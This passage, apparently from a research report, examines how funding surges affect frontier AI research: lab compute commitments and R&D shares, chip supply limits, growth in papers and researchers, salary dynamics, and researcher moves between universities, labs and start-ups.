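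Both labs have also promised to buy compute far into the future. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion in September. Anthropic's amended prospectus in November put its commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of compute spending, that sum would last about 23 years.

Totals like these depend heavily on which contracts people count. From Anthropic's original October prospectus, Forlini arrived at $542 billion to $567 billion, Tully at $630 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Tully's figure covers seven contracts, and 70% of that amount is non-cancellable. Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

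Many suppliers have invested in the labs they supply. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. The chip designer Broadcom may lend it up to $42 billion for infrastructure, with another $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. When a supplier's investment comes back as rent, the supplier's sales rise without new demand from outside the industry. The arrangement also concentrates risk, because a supplier whose customer fails loses both a buyer and an investment.

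Even so, Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute. Anthropic's finances are consistent with this conclusion. At the end of September the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay for more than three years of compute at its third-quarter rate. But Anthropic was the fastest-growing lab, and the conclusion is harder to apply to OpenAI.

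### How much of the money reaches research

AIAIAI.FYI estimates that AI investment from the start of 2025 to early December 2026 totaled about $1.78 trillion. The estimate adds venture funding to capital spending, so it counts some money twice. If Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic uses it to rent Amazon's chips, and Amazon spends the rent on more chips, the total rises by $10 billion, even though only $5 billion was spent on chips.

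The capital spending also covers much besides AI. Company filings do not separate AI data centres from other data centres, and Amazon's spending includes warehouses. Axios reports that some of the capital spending goes to upkeep, and some to leases and power contracts for future sites.

Epoch AI's estimates in the first section imply that most operating AI chips serve companies other than the frontier labs. The labs divide their share between research and customers. By a rough calculation, if the labs have slightly less than half of the world's AI compute and use half of that for R&D, frontier R&D gets under a quarter of the total. If final training runs take a tenth of R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they use only about 2% of the world's AI compute.

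No lab regularly publishes a full account of how it uses its compute, so the evidence is a mixture of press reports, filings and estimates:

| Lab and period | Division of compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3 billion training, $1 billion research, $1.8 billion inference | Press reports, collected by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half R&D, half inference | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
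| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion R&D, $2.7 billion inference | Epoch AI, from press reports of company projections |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion to R&D, under a third to customers | Company prospectus |

The 2024 figures come from Epoch AI, which notes that OpenAI spread the cost of its research compute over several years, so the $1 billion understates what it bought. Downing (2026) reports how Anthropic's prospectus divides its compute in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

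The share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to R&D fell as ChatGPT gained users. OpenAI has to serve about a billion people, most of whom pay nothing, while Anthropic gets about 85% of its revenue from businesses. A surge in public interest can therefore take chips away from research until new capacity arrives. OpenAI's research still grew in absolute terms. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025 at about $9 billion, nearly twice the 2024 figure.

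Experiments also take most of the R&D compute at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax's final training runs look somewhat more expensive than OpenAI's, largely because of a video model. Excluding video models, the median estimate is that final runs take 12.2% of MiniMax's R&D compute, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. The pattern thus extends beyond OpenAI, although three companies are a small sample.

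In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that the public should be able to track how labs allocate compute, and gives its own figures. It estimated that in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute and research carried out by AI systems used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That week may not be typical, since one large training run could change the percentages considerably.

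Outsiders are unsure how much compute some labs have. Epoch AI estimates it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The 90% range for Google DeepMind is wide, from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

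### When there is more money than capacity

If buyers double their budgets and manufacturers can deliver only 20% more chips, the average price of a chip rises by two-thirds. Most of the new money then goes to suppliers as higher prices, and labs get little extra compute.

In the spring of 2026, Todd reported that the price of renting a given amount of compute had risen by 30% in four months, after historically falling by around 30% a year as chips improved. He was not sure whether this was a lasting change or a temporary effect of demand for Anthropic's coding agents. Anthropic's third-quarter results suggest that the shortage continued. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its compute bill, and said this cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under long contracts. Its research capacity must therefore have grown less than its spending.

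Demand for computing power appears to be growing faster than the industry can build it. In an informal estimate summarised in *The Epoch Brief*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that the number of tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold, though the two are hard to compare directly.

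Better chips and software help labs get more from limited supplies of computing power and electricity. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's electrical capacity grew about ninefold while its computing power grew about 17-fold, so each gigawatt supported nearly twice as much computing. Bengio and colleagues still list energy among the bottlenecks that could slow or halt progress before 2030.

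A lab with money can also outbid another user for existing chips. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX, which now runs Musk's AI lab as well as its rocket business. Google rents from SpaceX too. Both companies get more compute quickly, but SpaceX might otherwise have used some of it for its own AI research.

Chip supply was more flexible during the ChatGPT surge because AI processors for servers brought in only about 6% of TSMC's revenue in mid-2023, so the company could switch more of its existing production to them. As AI's share of chip production grows, less capacity is left to convert, and chipmakers have to build new factories before they can make more AI chips.

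The frontier labs' compute has so far grown faster than the total chip supply because the labs have taken a larger share of it. If OpenAI's compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, OpenAI would go from about 12% of the total at the end of 2025 to all of it in roughly five years. Well before then, the labs' growth would have to slow towards that of total chip production. Epoch AI thinks this limit could begin to matter within a few years. It argues that, with AI capital spending already approaching $1 trillion a year, building fast enough to avoid the slowdown would require dramatic changes in the economy.

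## How new researchers enter the field

Training a researcher usually takes longer than building a data centre, but a surge can still bring people into AI research quickly if they come from neighbouring fields. Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so estimates of how many have entered rely on conference submissions, author lists, university enrolments and company headcounts. After ChatGPT's release, some of these measures rose steeply and others fell.

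### Submissions, students and staff

NeurIPS and ICLR are two of the largest machine learning conferences. The NeurIPS figures below come from Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics, for years up to 2024, and from *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) for later years. The ICLR figures come from *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026). In *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026), Li, Niu and colleagues counted authors on arXiv, the main website where computer scientists post papers before peer review. The doctoral figures come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers computing departments in the United States and Canada. The undergraduate figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026).

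| Series | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted to NeurIPS | 1,678 in 2014, 9,467 in 2020, 10,411 in 2022 | 15,671 in 2024, 21,575 in 2025, 30,709 in 2026 |
| Papers reviewed for ICLR | 4,833 for 2023 | 11,423 for 2025, 18,791 for 2026, 40,458 for 2027 |
| Authors of computer science papers on arXiv | About 156,000 in 2021 | About 309,000 in 2025 |
| Applications for doctoral places | 19,913 in 2022 | 35,490 in 2025 |
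| New computer science doctoral students | 1,714 in 2021, a peak | Down 15% in 2025 |
| Computing undergraduates at four-year US institutions | A decade of rapid growth | Down 8.1% in autumn 2025, to about 606,000 |

NeurIPS submissions grew by about 33% a year from 2014 to 2020, barely grew for two years, and then grew by about 31% a year from 2022 to 2026. Average growth since ChatGPT has been no faster than in the late 2010s, but the annual rate has risen from 19% in 2023 to 42% in 2026. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel puts the 2026 total at around 40,000, which would make that year's growth much higher than 42%.

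Submissions for ICLR 2023 closed in autumn 2022, about two months before ChatGPT appeared, and that edition was already over 40% larger than the previous one. The most striking change came much later, when the number of reviewed papers more than doubled between the 2026 and 2027 editions. Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that the 2027 edition would have had about 14,000 fewer papers if growth had continued at its 2023–2025 rate. Reiter (2026) reports a similar jump in the shared review system for language processing conferences, from 8,000 submissions to 17,000 between equivalent rounds in 2025 and 2026.

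Undergraduate enrolment in computing continued to fall in spring 2026, when it was 8.4% lower than a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Graduate enrolment in computing fell by 14% in autumn 2025, although total enrolment in US higher education was growing. The Computing Research Association points to visa and immigration problems and to the large groups of students who started in 2021 and 2022 and have now finished. The excitement that draws money into AI may also keep some students out of computing by making them worry that AI will take over junior programming jobs.

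Doctoral applications rose by 78% between 2022 and 2025, mostly from international students, yet fewer people started computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2021. Some of the increase probably came from people applying to more universities each. Even so, the figures suggest that the number of funded places limits entry more than demand does.

Companies responded faster than universities. Altman said in January 2023 that OpenAI had 375 employees, and by that November it had about 770. These totals include sales, legal and policy staff, and the labs rarely give comparable counts of their technical staff over time. Credits on research papers are a rough substitute. OpenAI named 31 authors on the GPT-3 paper in 2020 and more than 200 contributors to GPT-4 in 2023, including some non-technical staff. OpenAI had trained GPT-4's base model before ChatGPT came out, so much of the growth between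 the two papers happened before the surge.

Some people who join the labs come from physics and mathematics. Jared Kaplan, for example, was a theoretical physicist before he helped OpenAI researchers work out formulas relating a language model's performance to its size, data and training compute. He co-founded Anthropic a year later. But people like Kaplan are a small share of those entering the wider field. Li and colleagues studied new computer science authors on arXiv who had previously published only in other fields, and found that nearly three-quarters came from engineering or from the life sciences and medicine. The rest came from physics, mathematics and all other subjects combined. Many of the newcomers from medicine are probably applying AI to medical problems, which does little to bring AGI closer.

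### Why paper counts are a poor measure of people

Until 2025, the number of papers rose roughly in line with the number of authors. Li and colleagues split the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so each author of a four-person paper gets a quarter. The total number of papers then equals the number of authors multiplied by their average output. By this method, growth in the number of authors accounts for 98.9% of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv from 2022 to 2025. Giving all the credit to the first author lowers the share to 91.1%.

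Average output per author held steady because two opposite changes offset each other. People who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41%, from 0.70 papers a year to 0.99. New authors, who made up two-thirds of all authors in 2025, averaged only 0.33. These figures imply that continuing authors supplied about a quarter of the net increase in papers.

Author counts also overstate the number of new researchers. A student who helps with one paper counts as much as someone who works on AI full time, and the average number of authors per paper rose from 2.6 in 2010–2012 to 4.8 in 2023–2025. More than half of the people counted in 2021 posted no computer science paper on arXiv in 2025. About three-quarters of the people who first posted one between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so they were new to arXiv and often to the field, but not to research.

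AI tools further weaken the link between the number of papers and the number of people writing them. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi and colleagues looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in about two million preprints. They found that researchers who began using AI went on to post about a third more papers on arXiv and over 50% more on two other preprint sites. These estimates may be too high. Li and colleagues point out that dating a person's adoption of AI from their first AI-assisted paper tends to pick out periods when that person was publishing a lot anyway.

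Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, studied peer-reviewed articles by 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences. They identified words that became much more common after ChatGPT's release, and classed researchers as AI-assisted writers if those words made up a larger share of their titles and abstracts than before. They then matched each AI-assisted writer with a similar researcher whose writing had not changed in this way, and compared how the two groups' output changed. The AI-assisted writers published 19% more in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. Other ways of defining the groups gave between 52% and 88% for 2025. The average prestige of the journals barely changed, so the extra articles were not simply work that good journals had rejected.

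Matching cannot rule out that ambitious researchers adopted AI sooner and would have published more anyway. The result is also for social scientists, and computer scientists may gain more or less from AI. But if AI raised every author's output by 72%, a conference would receive 72% more papers without anyone new entering the field.

Heavy use of AI does not always lead to a flood of papers. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports signs of AI writing in 25% to 50% of economics working papers by summer 2026. The number of working papers was growing substantially by then, but submissions to conferences and journals had risen less. Economists may have spent some of the time they saved improving papers they would have written anyway.

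The clearest break from trend is in mathematics, where arXiv listed 47,127 papers in the first eight months of 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) estimated how many there would have been if mathematics had kept growing in line with other subjects. They based the estimate on a weighted mixture of 18 other arXiv sections that had closely followed mathematics from 2018 to 2025. The actual number was 11.9% higher than their estimate of 42,113. Other reasonable versions of the comparison gave differences of between 9.6% and 14.9%.

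When Nee and colleagues ran the same test on other sections, mathematics had the largest break of the 15 sections that fitted well enough to compare. It would rank first by chance about one time in 15, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. The 11.9% excludes any AI-driven rise that mathematics shared with physics and computer science, where researchers also use AI, because the prediction already includes that rise.

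Much of the growth came from people writing more papers each. The proportion of mathematics authors with at least five papers in eight months rose from 2.45% to 3.80%, and the proportion with at least ten more than doubled, to 0.49%. The study's figures imply that the number of authors grew by about 17%, roughly half as fast as the number of papers. Before 2026, mathematics output had stayed within 2% of the prediction every year since ChatGPT's release. This timing suggests that the stronger models of 2026 are a more likely cause than the original surge of interest. The ICLR jump came in the same year, though Arbuzov and colleagues stress that their data cannot show what caused it.

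A paper may also represent less human work than it used to. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) examined statements of who did what in 117,211 articles in the journal PLOS ONE. After ChatGPT's release, fewer members of each team took part in tasks such as planning the study and writing it up than expected from earlier trends.

Submission totals will be even harder to interpret from now on because organisers have started to limit them. For 2027, ICLR allowed no author more than 20 papers. It also restricted authors to one paper on which nobody was qualified to review for the conference, after finding that about 20% of submissions the year before had no such author. arXiv decided in 2026 to cap individual submissions as well, according to Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*

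### Why the supply of researchers responds slowly

A doctorate in computer science usually takes five or six years in the United States, so someone who applied because of ChatGPT would finish in about 2029. The delay is already visible among undergraduates. Departments in the Taulbee Survey awarded 11.9% more computing bachelor's degrees in the latest year, even though total undergraduate enrollment was falling. Most of those graduates had enrolled four or five years earlier.

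Labs can save time by hiring people who already have most of the skills. OpenAI, for instance, has run a six-month paid residency for people from fields such as physics and mathematics. But newcomers generally need guidance from experienced researchers, whose numbers grow slowly. Universities have also been losing potential supervisors to companies since well before ChatGPT. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* found that new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada split almost evenly between industry and academia in 2011. By 2022, about 71% went to industry and 20% to academia.

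Conference records give a rough idea of the shortage. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), ICLR doubled its list of reviewers between 2024 and 2025 but added only 32% more area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers and recommend which papers to accept. Submissions rose by 60%, so the number per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. Chairing and supervising are different jobs, but both require years of experience. Experienced colleagues may also affect whether newcomers stay. Li and colleagues found that people whose first computer science paper had an established co-author were 19 percentage points more likely to publish another within three years. Established researchers may choose to work with more promising newcomers, so their help may not explain all of the difference.

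Students outside the labs also lack computing power. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers in 2024 and found that only about 10% had access to Nvidia's H100 chips. Training more students will do little for research on the largest models if those students can't run the experiments.

If funding rises faster than the number of researchers, some of the money goes into higher pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee compared US government research spending with the wages of scientists and engineers over about 25 years. Salaries make up most research spending, and he found that extra funding raised them significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that estimates that ignore these pay rises may overstate the effect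 of research funding by 30% to 50%.

If a lab's salary budget rises by 20% and pay rises by 8%, the lab can buy only about 11% more labour. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for employers whose budgets have not grown, so some of the lab's hiring reduces research elsewhere. Goolsbee's estimates cover government funding of many fields, whereas AI companies can recruit from a large pool of software engineers, so raises may absorb less of the new money at the junior level. They probably absorb more of it for the few people who have already trained frontier models, as those people's pay offers in 2025 suggest.

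Higher pay eventually attracts more students, but they may graduate too late to benefit. *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), by the economist Richard Freeman, describes students who choose a subject based on current salaries and graduate several years later, when everyone who made the same choice is also looking for work.

Suppose 1,000 people graduate each year and start on $100,000, until a surge in demand raises the starting salary to $150,000. Suppose also that every extra $10,000 in salary attracts 80 more students, and that every extra 100 graduates lower the salary by $10,000. Five years later there are 1,400 graduates and the salary has fallen to $110,000. The lower salary attracts fewer new students, so the next group has only 1,080 graduates and the salary recovers to $142,000. The swings get smaller until the market settles at about 1,220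 graduates and $128,000.

Similarly, students entered American physics in large numbers after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and the number of doctorates peaked around 1970, when government research spending was already falling. Critics doubt that students are so short-sighted. In *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen found that engineering students' choices followed long-run career prospects fairly well, without the systematic mistakes that Freeman's model predicts. The recent fall in computing enrolments fits either view, since students may be reacting to today's weak market for junior programmers or correctly expecting fewer such jobs in future.

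Employers can avoid the wait by recruiting established scientists from other fields, but this is expensive. Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) compared the topics of targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health with applicants' previous publications to estimate how much money it took to draw scientists away from their usual work. Even a small change of direction required a substantial increase in expected funding. These were biomedical scientists with laboratories and reputations to protect, so a young physicist who works mainly with a computer can probably switch for less money.

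Researchers who switch fields tend to produce less influential work at first. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how far researchers had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those they had cited before. Across millions of papers, the further a researcher had moved, the less likely the new paper was to be among the most cited in its field and year. This penalty has grown over the past five decades. It also appeared when outside events pushed scientists into new subjects, as COVID-19 did in 2020, which makes it less likely that the penalty exists simply because weaker researchers are the ones who move. These results are averages, so a few physicists can still have a large influence on AI even if most people who change fields struggle.

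### How newcomers divide between capability and safety

Some newcomers work on making models more capable, and others work on safety, which aims to keep AI systems under control and prevent them from causing serious harm. The most detailed public count of safety researchers is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which lists organisations and estimates the number of full-time staff at each. Its totals are about 600 people in technical safety research and 500 in related non-technical work such as policy, up from estimates of about 300 and 100 for 2022.

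Technical safety research doubled in three years, while the number of computer science authors on arXiv took four years to double. Safety research seems to have kept up with the growth of the field, though from a very small base. The count of safety researchers depends on judgement about whom to include, and it probably misses many academics who work on relevant problems without using the word "safety". It also predates the events of 2026.

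There is no equivalent count for capability research. Comparing 600 safety researchers with 309,000 authors would exaggerate the imbalance, because most of those authors don't work on frontier models. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used an automated classifier to estimate that about 2% of AI articles published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. Article counts are a poor measure of research inside companies, which publish only part of their work. Anthropic estimated that safety used about 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026. That is a more direct measure, but it could understate safety's share of researchers if safety experiments need less compute per person than capability experiments.

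Safety research and capabilities research also overlap. Christiano and others developed the training method behind ChatGPT partly to make AI systems safer. A count by job title would include them as safety researchers, regardless of how their work affected the pace of AGI research.

Safety research has the same shortage of experienced people as the rest of AI. MATS, a training programme, pairs newcomers with established safety researchers for about ten weeks. In summer 2025 it took on roughly 100 people, equal to a sixth of the technical staff McAleese counted. If most of them stay and enough established researchers are willing to mentor, one such programme can noticeably enlarge the field within a few years.

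## How established researchers move between universities, companies and start-ups

A lab that suddenly has more money can also hire established researchers. Unlike a physics student who takes up AI, an AI professor who joins Google or a Google researcher who joins OpenAI doesn't add to the number of AI researchers. Such a move speeds up research only if the new employer gains more from it than the old one loses.

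### When a move speeds up research

The most likely gain from moving to a company lab is access to computing power. Few academics can use the chips that frontier research needs, so a professor who joins such a lab may be able to run experiments that were previously impossible. The gain is smaller if the lab's chips are already busy, because the new hire's experiments displace colleagues' experiments. Someone who moves between two well-equipped labs gains less computing power, but may find better collaborators or a manager willing to back a neglected idea.

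Moves also disrupt work, because the old team loses someone who knew how its systems worked and the new hire needs time to learn different ones. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda followed star stock analysts who changed investment banks. The analysts' performance generally dropped at once and stayed lower for at least five years. The drop lasted only about two years for those who moved between equally capable banks, and those who moved to a more capable bank or brought colleagues with them had no significant drop.

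If the pattern among stock analysts holds for AI researchers, whose work is very different, professors who join well-equipped labs should lose little by moving. A researcher who moves alone between similar labs would be more likely to lose time.

### From universities to companies

Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018. One left in 2004, and 40 left in each of 2017 and 2018.

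*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau employment records and found that 68% worked in industry in 2019, up from 48% in 2001. The share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% at the start of the 2010s to 3.4% in 2021. About 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals and banks, so only some of these people joined AI labs.

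Top pay in industry and universities diverged sharply after AlexNet. In 2015 dollars, the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while the best-paid 1% in universities went from $301,000 to $392,000. After 2017, researchers under 40 began leaving universities for large, long-established companies more often. The yearly rate rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate of moves to other companies held steady.

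Akcigit and colleagues connect the second change to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. This is plausible because large companies had the data and chips to take advantage of the transformer. But AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol only a year earlier, and we can't tell the effects of the two events apart from the timing alone. The data also end before ChatGPT was released.

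More recent figures on new graduates point the other way. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 280 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took industry jobs in 2022 and 288 did in 2024. Over the same two years, the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Industry's share of graduates entering industry, academia or government therefore fell from 77% to 65%. (The 71% reported earlier for 2022 is lower because it also counts graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or doing something else.)

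Stanford HAI argues that these figures challenge the idea of a brain drain. The figures suggest that companies no longer absorb all the growth in new PhDs, but don't cover professors. A university can hire more junior researchers while losing the professors who would have supervised them.

Reports from 2026 suggest that more professors may be moving to AI companies. According to Zhang Yaqi's summary of an article in The Information, published on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that departures had risen sharply and that he expected most colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there. The Atlantic roughly counted at least 80 current or former professors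 at four leading AI companies, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr. Those moves took place over many years, so the total can't be compared with the 40 who left in 2018.

Labs have also begun recruiting well beyond computer science. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economics professors between May and July. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning one of the top prizes in mathematics. Moves like these may do little to speed up AGI, since the economists study AI's effects on jobs and Tsimerman will work on safety.

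Companies attract academics with research resources as well as money. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, worries about losing faculty to labs that offer computing power, data and the prospect of valuable shares, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Gonzalez said that if he had a company's research resources, he would find it very hard to return to a university where graduate students have so little equipment.

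### From one lab to another

In 2025 Meta tried to catch up with its competitors by hiring their researchers. In June Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but Meta's chief technology officer called the claim misleading. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years after turning down half as much. Pay packages for the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars that year, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026).

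Because experienced researchers are scarce, such offers can make commercial sense for a lab that spends heavily on compute. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute. A researcher who made that compute 1% more productive would be worth roughly $400 million a year to the company. The same reasoning applies when a lab tries to keep someone, so much of the money in a bidding war goes to people who would have done frontier research anyway.

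Hiring someone doesn't guarantee that they will stay. At least two researchers who left OpenAI for Meta in 2025 were back at OpenAI within weeks. The venture capital firm SignalFire, which tracks careers through online profiles, found in its 2025 *State of Talent Report* that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. It also found that 80% of Anthropic's employees stayed for at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Meta paid extraordinary sums but kept fewer people than Anthropic, which suggests that pay isn't decisive for many of them. (Most of the people in these figures joined before the 2025 offers, however.)

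Google lost two of its best-known researchers in one week of June 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer and co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic.

Shazeer had left Google before, in 2021, after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build, and then co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google brought him back in 2024 through a deal worth about $2.7 billion, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost, and he stayed less than two years. The sum also covered payments to Character.AI's investors and a license for its technology.

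Google had already broken up most of the AlphaFold team before Jumper left. According to ifanr, the Financial Times reported that Google had reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year and that nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors had left the company. Google had moved Jumper to a team working on AI coding. A Google vice-president said that the science group had widened its work without changing direction. Either way, Google's change of priorities probably disrupted the protein research more than competitors' offers did.

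Anthropic hired Andrej Karpathy in May 2026 without taking him from another frontier lab. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had already left it and started an education company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Founding Member Andrej Karpathy Takes Role at Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he joined the team responsible for the large training runs that give Claude its basic knowledge.

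### From labs to new companies

Well-known researchers can now raise large sums for a start-up before it has a product. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 when it had about ten employees. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati after she left OpenAI, raised $2 billion in its first round in 2025.

Jeff Dean, who had worked at Google since 1999, left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop with three other senior Google researchers. The company aims to build AI that can solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) announced in December that the company had raised $1.2 billion. It had 43 staff by then, so it had raised about $28 million per person.

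New companies can bring in money that would not otherwise have reached frontier research. Some of Discovery Loop's investors might have bought shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, instead, but that would not have given Dean's team its own research budget. Dean writes that the company already runs experiments on a scale comparable to that of much larger organisations and that its staff are at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere. He does not say what measures of productivity he used, and three months is too short to judge a research company by its results.

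The founders also had to rebuild tools they had left behind at Google. In its first days, Discovery Loop made its own systems for storing files, tracking changes to code and scheduling jobs on its computers. Starting again gave the team complete control over its experiments.

Alphabet lost four leading researchers but invested in their company, so it will share in any success. The Week's *Google* (2026) quotes the New York Times reporter Cade Metz, who thought Dean left for venture funding and the chance to run his own company. In the same management shake-up, Demis Hassabis went from running Google DeepMind to being Alphabet's chief scientist.

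A large first funding round does not guarantee that a start-up's team will stay together. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left for Meta in October 2025. Two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, just over a year after leaving it. Thinking Machines may have let them try ideas that OpenAI would have rejected, but it then had to replace its technical leaders.

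### How ideas travel with people

Frontier labs publish less about their methods than they used to, so job changes have become a more important way for ideas to spread. New hires can't legally bring code or confidential documents, but they know from experience which approaches failed and how large an experiment has to be before an idea starts to work. With that knowledge, a lab can avoid using months of compute on an approach that won't work.

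In *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal used patent citations to measure how much companies use the earlier inventions of people they hire. After a company hired an inventor, its citations of that inventor's earlier patents rose by about 219% on average. Almost half the increase came from the inventors continuing to build on their own work, so their colleagues picked up the ideas more slowly than the total suggests. In AI, a lab that hires one member of a team may also depend on that person for a long time before the method becomes common knowledge.

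People can also take methods with them when they start a new lab. Several of the researchers who developed GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They already knew how to train a large language model, and within about two years Anthropic had a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT.

The law affects how quickly researchers can move between companies. California, where most of the American labs are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Britain allows such agreements within limits, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing British staff on paid leave for up to a year. By the end of that leave, much of what they know about current models will be out of date.

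But labs can catch up without hiring each other's staff. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. DeepSeek published R1 and its method four months later. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Seeing that a method works may be enough for a capable team to rediscover it. Job changes therefore probably do more to narrow the gaps between labs than to push the best models forward, although they prevent some duplicated research.

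### What universities lose

Gofman and Jin studied how the departure of AI professors affects students, using a sample of 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI start-ups. For each university, they calculated the proportion of AI professors who had left in the years before each class graduated. They then compared universities, controlling for graduation year, lasting differences between universities and changes in each computer science department's ranking.

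A one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured professors four to six years before students graduated was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders and 20% less early funding for their companies, or about $1.66 million. These departures usually happened before the students arrived. Departures in the last three years before graduation had no significant effect, perhaps because the students had already learned from those professors.

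Gofman and Jin also tested other explanations for the fall in start-ups. A local economic slump would have hurt start-ups near the university most, but 87% of the founders had set up in another city, and the effect was stronger for them. Other information technology start-ups founded by graduates of the same universities did not decline. The number of students with prestigious AI fellowships did not fall either, so the best applicants had apparently not gone elsewhere. The remaining explanation, that students learned less about AI, is convincing but not proven. The effect of fewer start-ups on AGI is also uncertain, because most of the companies worked on ordinary applications such as retail and supply chains.

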